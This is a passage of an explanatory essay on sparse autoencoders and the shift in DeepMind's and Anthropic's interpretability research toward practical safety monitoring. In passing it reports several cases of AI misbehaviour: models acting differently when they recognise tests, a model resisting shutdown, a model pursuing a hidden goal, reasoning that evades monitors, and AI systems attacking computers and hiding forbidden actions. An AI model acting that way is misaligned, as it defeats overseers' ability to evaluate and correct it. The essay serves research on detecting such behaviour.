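Dictionaries have a better record when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. While preparing the harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions, so a classifier could have done well without learning anything about harm. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, and this change also helped the linear probe. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with probes alone. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found such differences by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe.

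Peng and colleagues, who later proposed the theory of atomic features, drew the same distinction in June 2025. They recommended SAEs for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. This fits most of the results so far, since probing and steering tests start with a known concept.

The best evidence for discovery includes a check on the model's behavior. Researchers studying why models invent facts found latents that seemed to respond to people and things the model had information about, or to those it did not. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that steering with these latents made models invent answers instead of saying they didn't know, or say "I don't know" to simple questions. This is evidence that the directions affect the model's behavior, though not that each is a single, indivisible feature.

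Simple alternatives can do well at discovery too. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other teams tried to find it. SAEs helped, but Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. He saw this mainly as a sign that interpretability tools are needed less often than researchers had assumed.

Marks thinks only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value comes from finding unexpected problems. He places more value on cases where people know the concept but have no data that isolates it. In one test, a classifier that identified professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Researchers could remove this influence by switching off latents they judged to be about gender, without labeled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the test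 was easier than it had seemed. Marks still expects the method to be useful where no such shortcut exists. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if people put enough effort into creating the data.

One commenter in the same discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group unlabeled data. SAEs can give a quick first view of what is in a model, but they leave odd gaps and draw boundaries that people have to correct. Someone who wants only this first view has little reason to care whether the dictionary is unique. Marks was content to use SAEs this way, but he accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features had more reason to be disappointed.

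### DeepMind's pragmatic approach

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had already changed direction on SAEs, changed the direction of its whole program. It gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks and chose problems that could help prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The team recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are practical tests on today's models that stand in for a long-term goal. It also recommends that researchers try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

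The team used its own SAE research as a cautionary example. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, often measuring progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The team found these measurements hard to interpret, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. It thought it had learned far more from practical tests, such as the harmful-intent experiment.

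Anthropic provided a second example in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. As with harmful intent, though, the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

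Most of the team's reasons concern usefulness and time. They want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they give particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence is two to five years away. They also think it is easier to have an impact in newer areas, such as models that reason at length before answering, than in a crowded field like SAEs. These reasons would apply even if every network had a perfect sparse basis that took 20 years to find.

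Cost also matters, because researchers have to train a dictionary for each model before they can use it. Smith and colleagues had already suggested accepting lower quality in exchange for cheaper SAEs. When DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, it found the cause by reading the model's reasoning and rewriting the prompt. Conflicting instructions had confused the model, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority.

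Some of the reasons do concern networks. Google DeepMind writes that dictionary methods leave a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". It also mentions features spread over several layers, and the tendency of a network's other parts to compensate when researchers disable one. But the lasting error was known before the team changed course, and its cause is still unclear. The team says it can't rule out that more ambitious approaches would succeed with more time and investment.

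DeepMind did not abandon dictionaries. It released Gemma Scope 2, which Longterm Wiki's *Gemma Scope 2* describes as an updated suite of SAEs for Gemma models, meant to help safety researchers interpret them. The team also remained interested in SAE research aimed at tasks such as finding evidence that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. This is consistent with its stated position that SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

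### Anthropic's use of dictionaries in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic described how its researchers use SAEs in safety work. They find transcripts where a model behaves worryingly and look for important latents, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use these latents to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs.

The main difficulty is the number of latent activations. If 50 latents are active on each token, a 500-token reply has 25,000 activations, many of them about grammar or word choice. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows program tried training an SAE on the residual stream averaged over a whole conversation turn, which leaves only 50 active latents for the same reply.

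In one conversation, an assistant gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The correct answer is 88. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned arithmetic and digits, while the turn-averaged SAE detected wrong answers in number puzzles. In a broader test on Qwen 2.5 7B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, could identify the right turn among ten 95 percent of the time from ordinary latents and 74 percent of the time from turn-averaged latents. But it preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn in 77 percent of cases.

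Neither SAE was better for every purpose, which gives some support to the view that the best description depends on the question. But the two SAEs were trained on different data, one on single tokens and one on averages, so this does not show that the same activations have several equally correct decompositions.

Anthropic has also developed an alternative that doesn't use a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. During a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark that requires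 diagnosing a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents using the method outperformed the alternatives and could succeed even without that model's training data.

Like SAEs, this method has the weakness that its training does not directly reward explanations that are faithful to the model's computation. Its success also does not settle whether models represent concepts as sparse features, because a sentence can describe an activation even if the network stores its concepts as curves or something denser.

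### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward studying models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

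Much of his explanation is about urgency. Developers have often monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" during such incidents, and they can't wait for a complete account of the network.

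Lindsey also writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be more practical. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The need for monitoring would justify the change of course even if dictionaries had worked well but slowly, so it is almost no evidence about the structure of networks. The difficulty of giving a complete account of a network is more relevant. Anthropic had trained some of the largest dictionaries, including a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, so its experience is some evidence that scale alone would not be enough. But a network would be hard to decompose whether it lacked a sparse linear basis or had sparse features that current training objectives fail to find.
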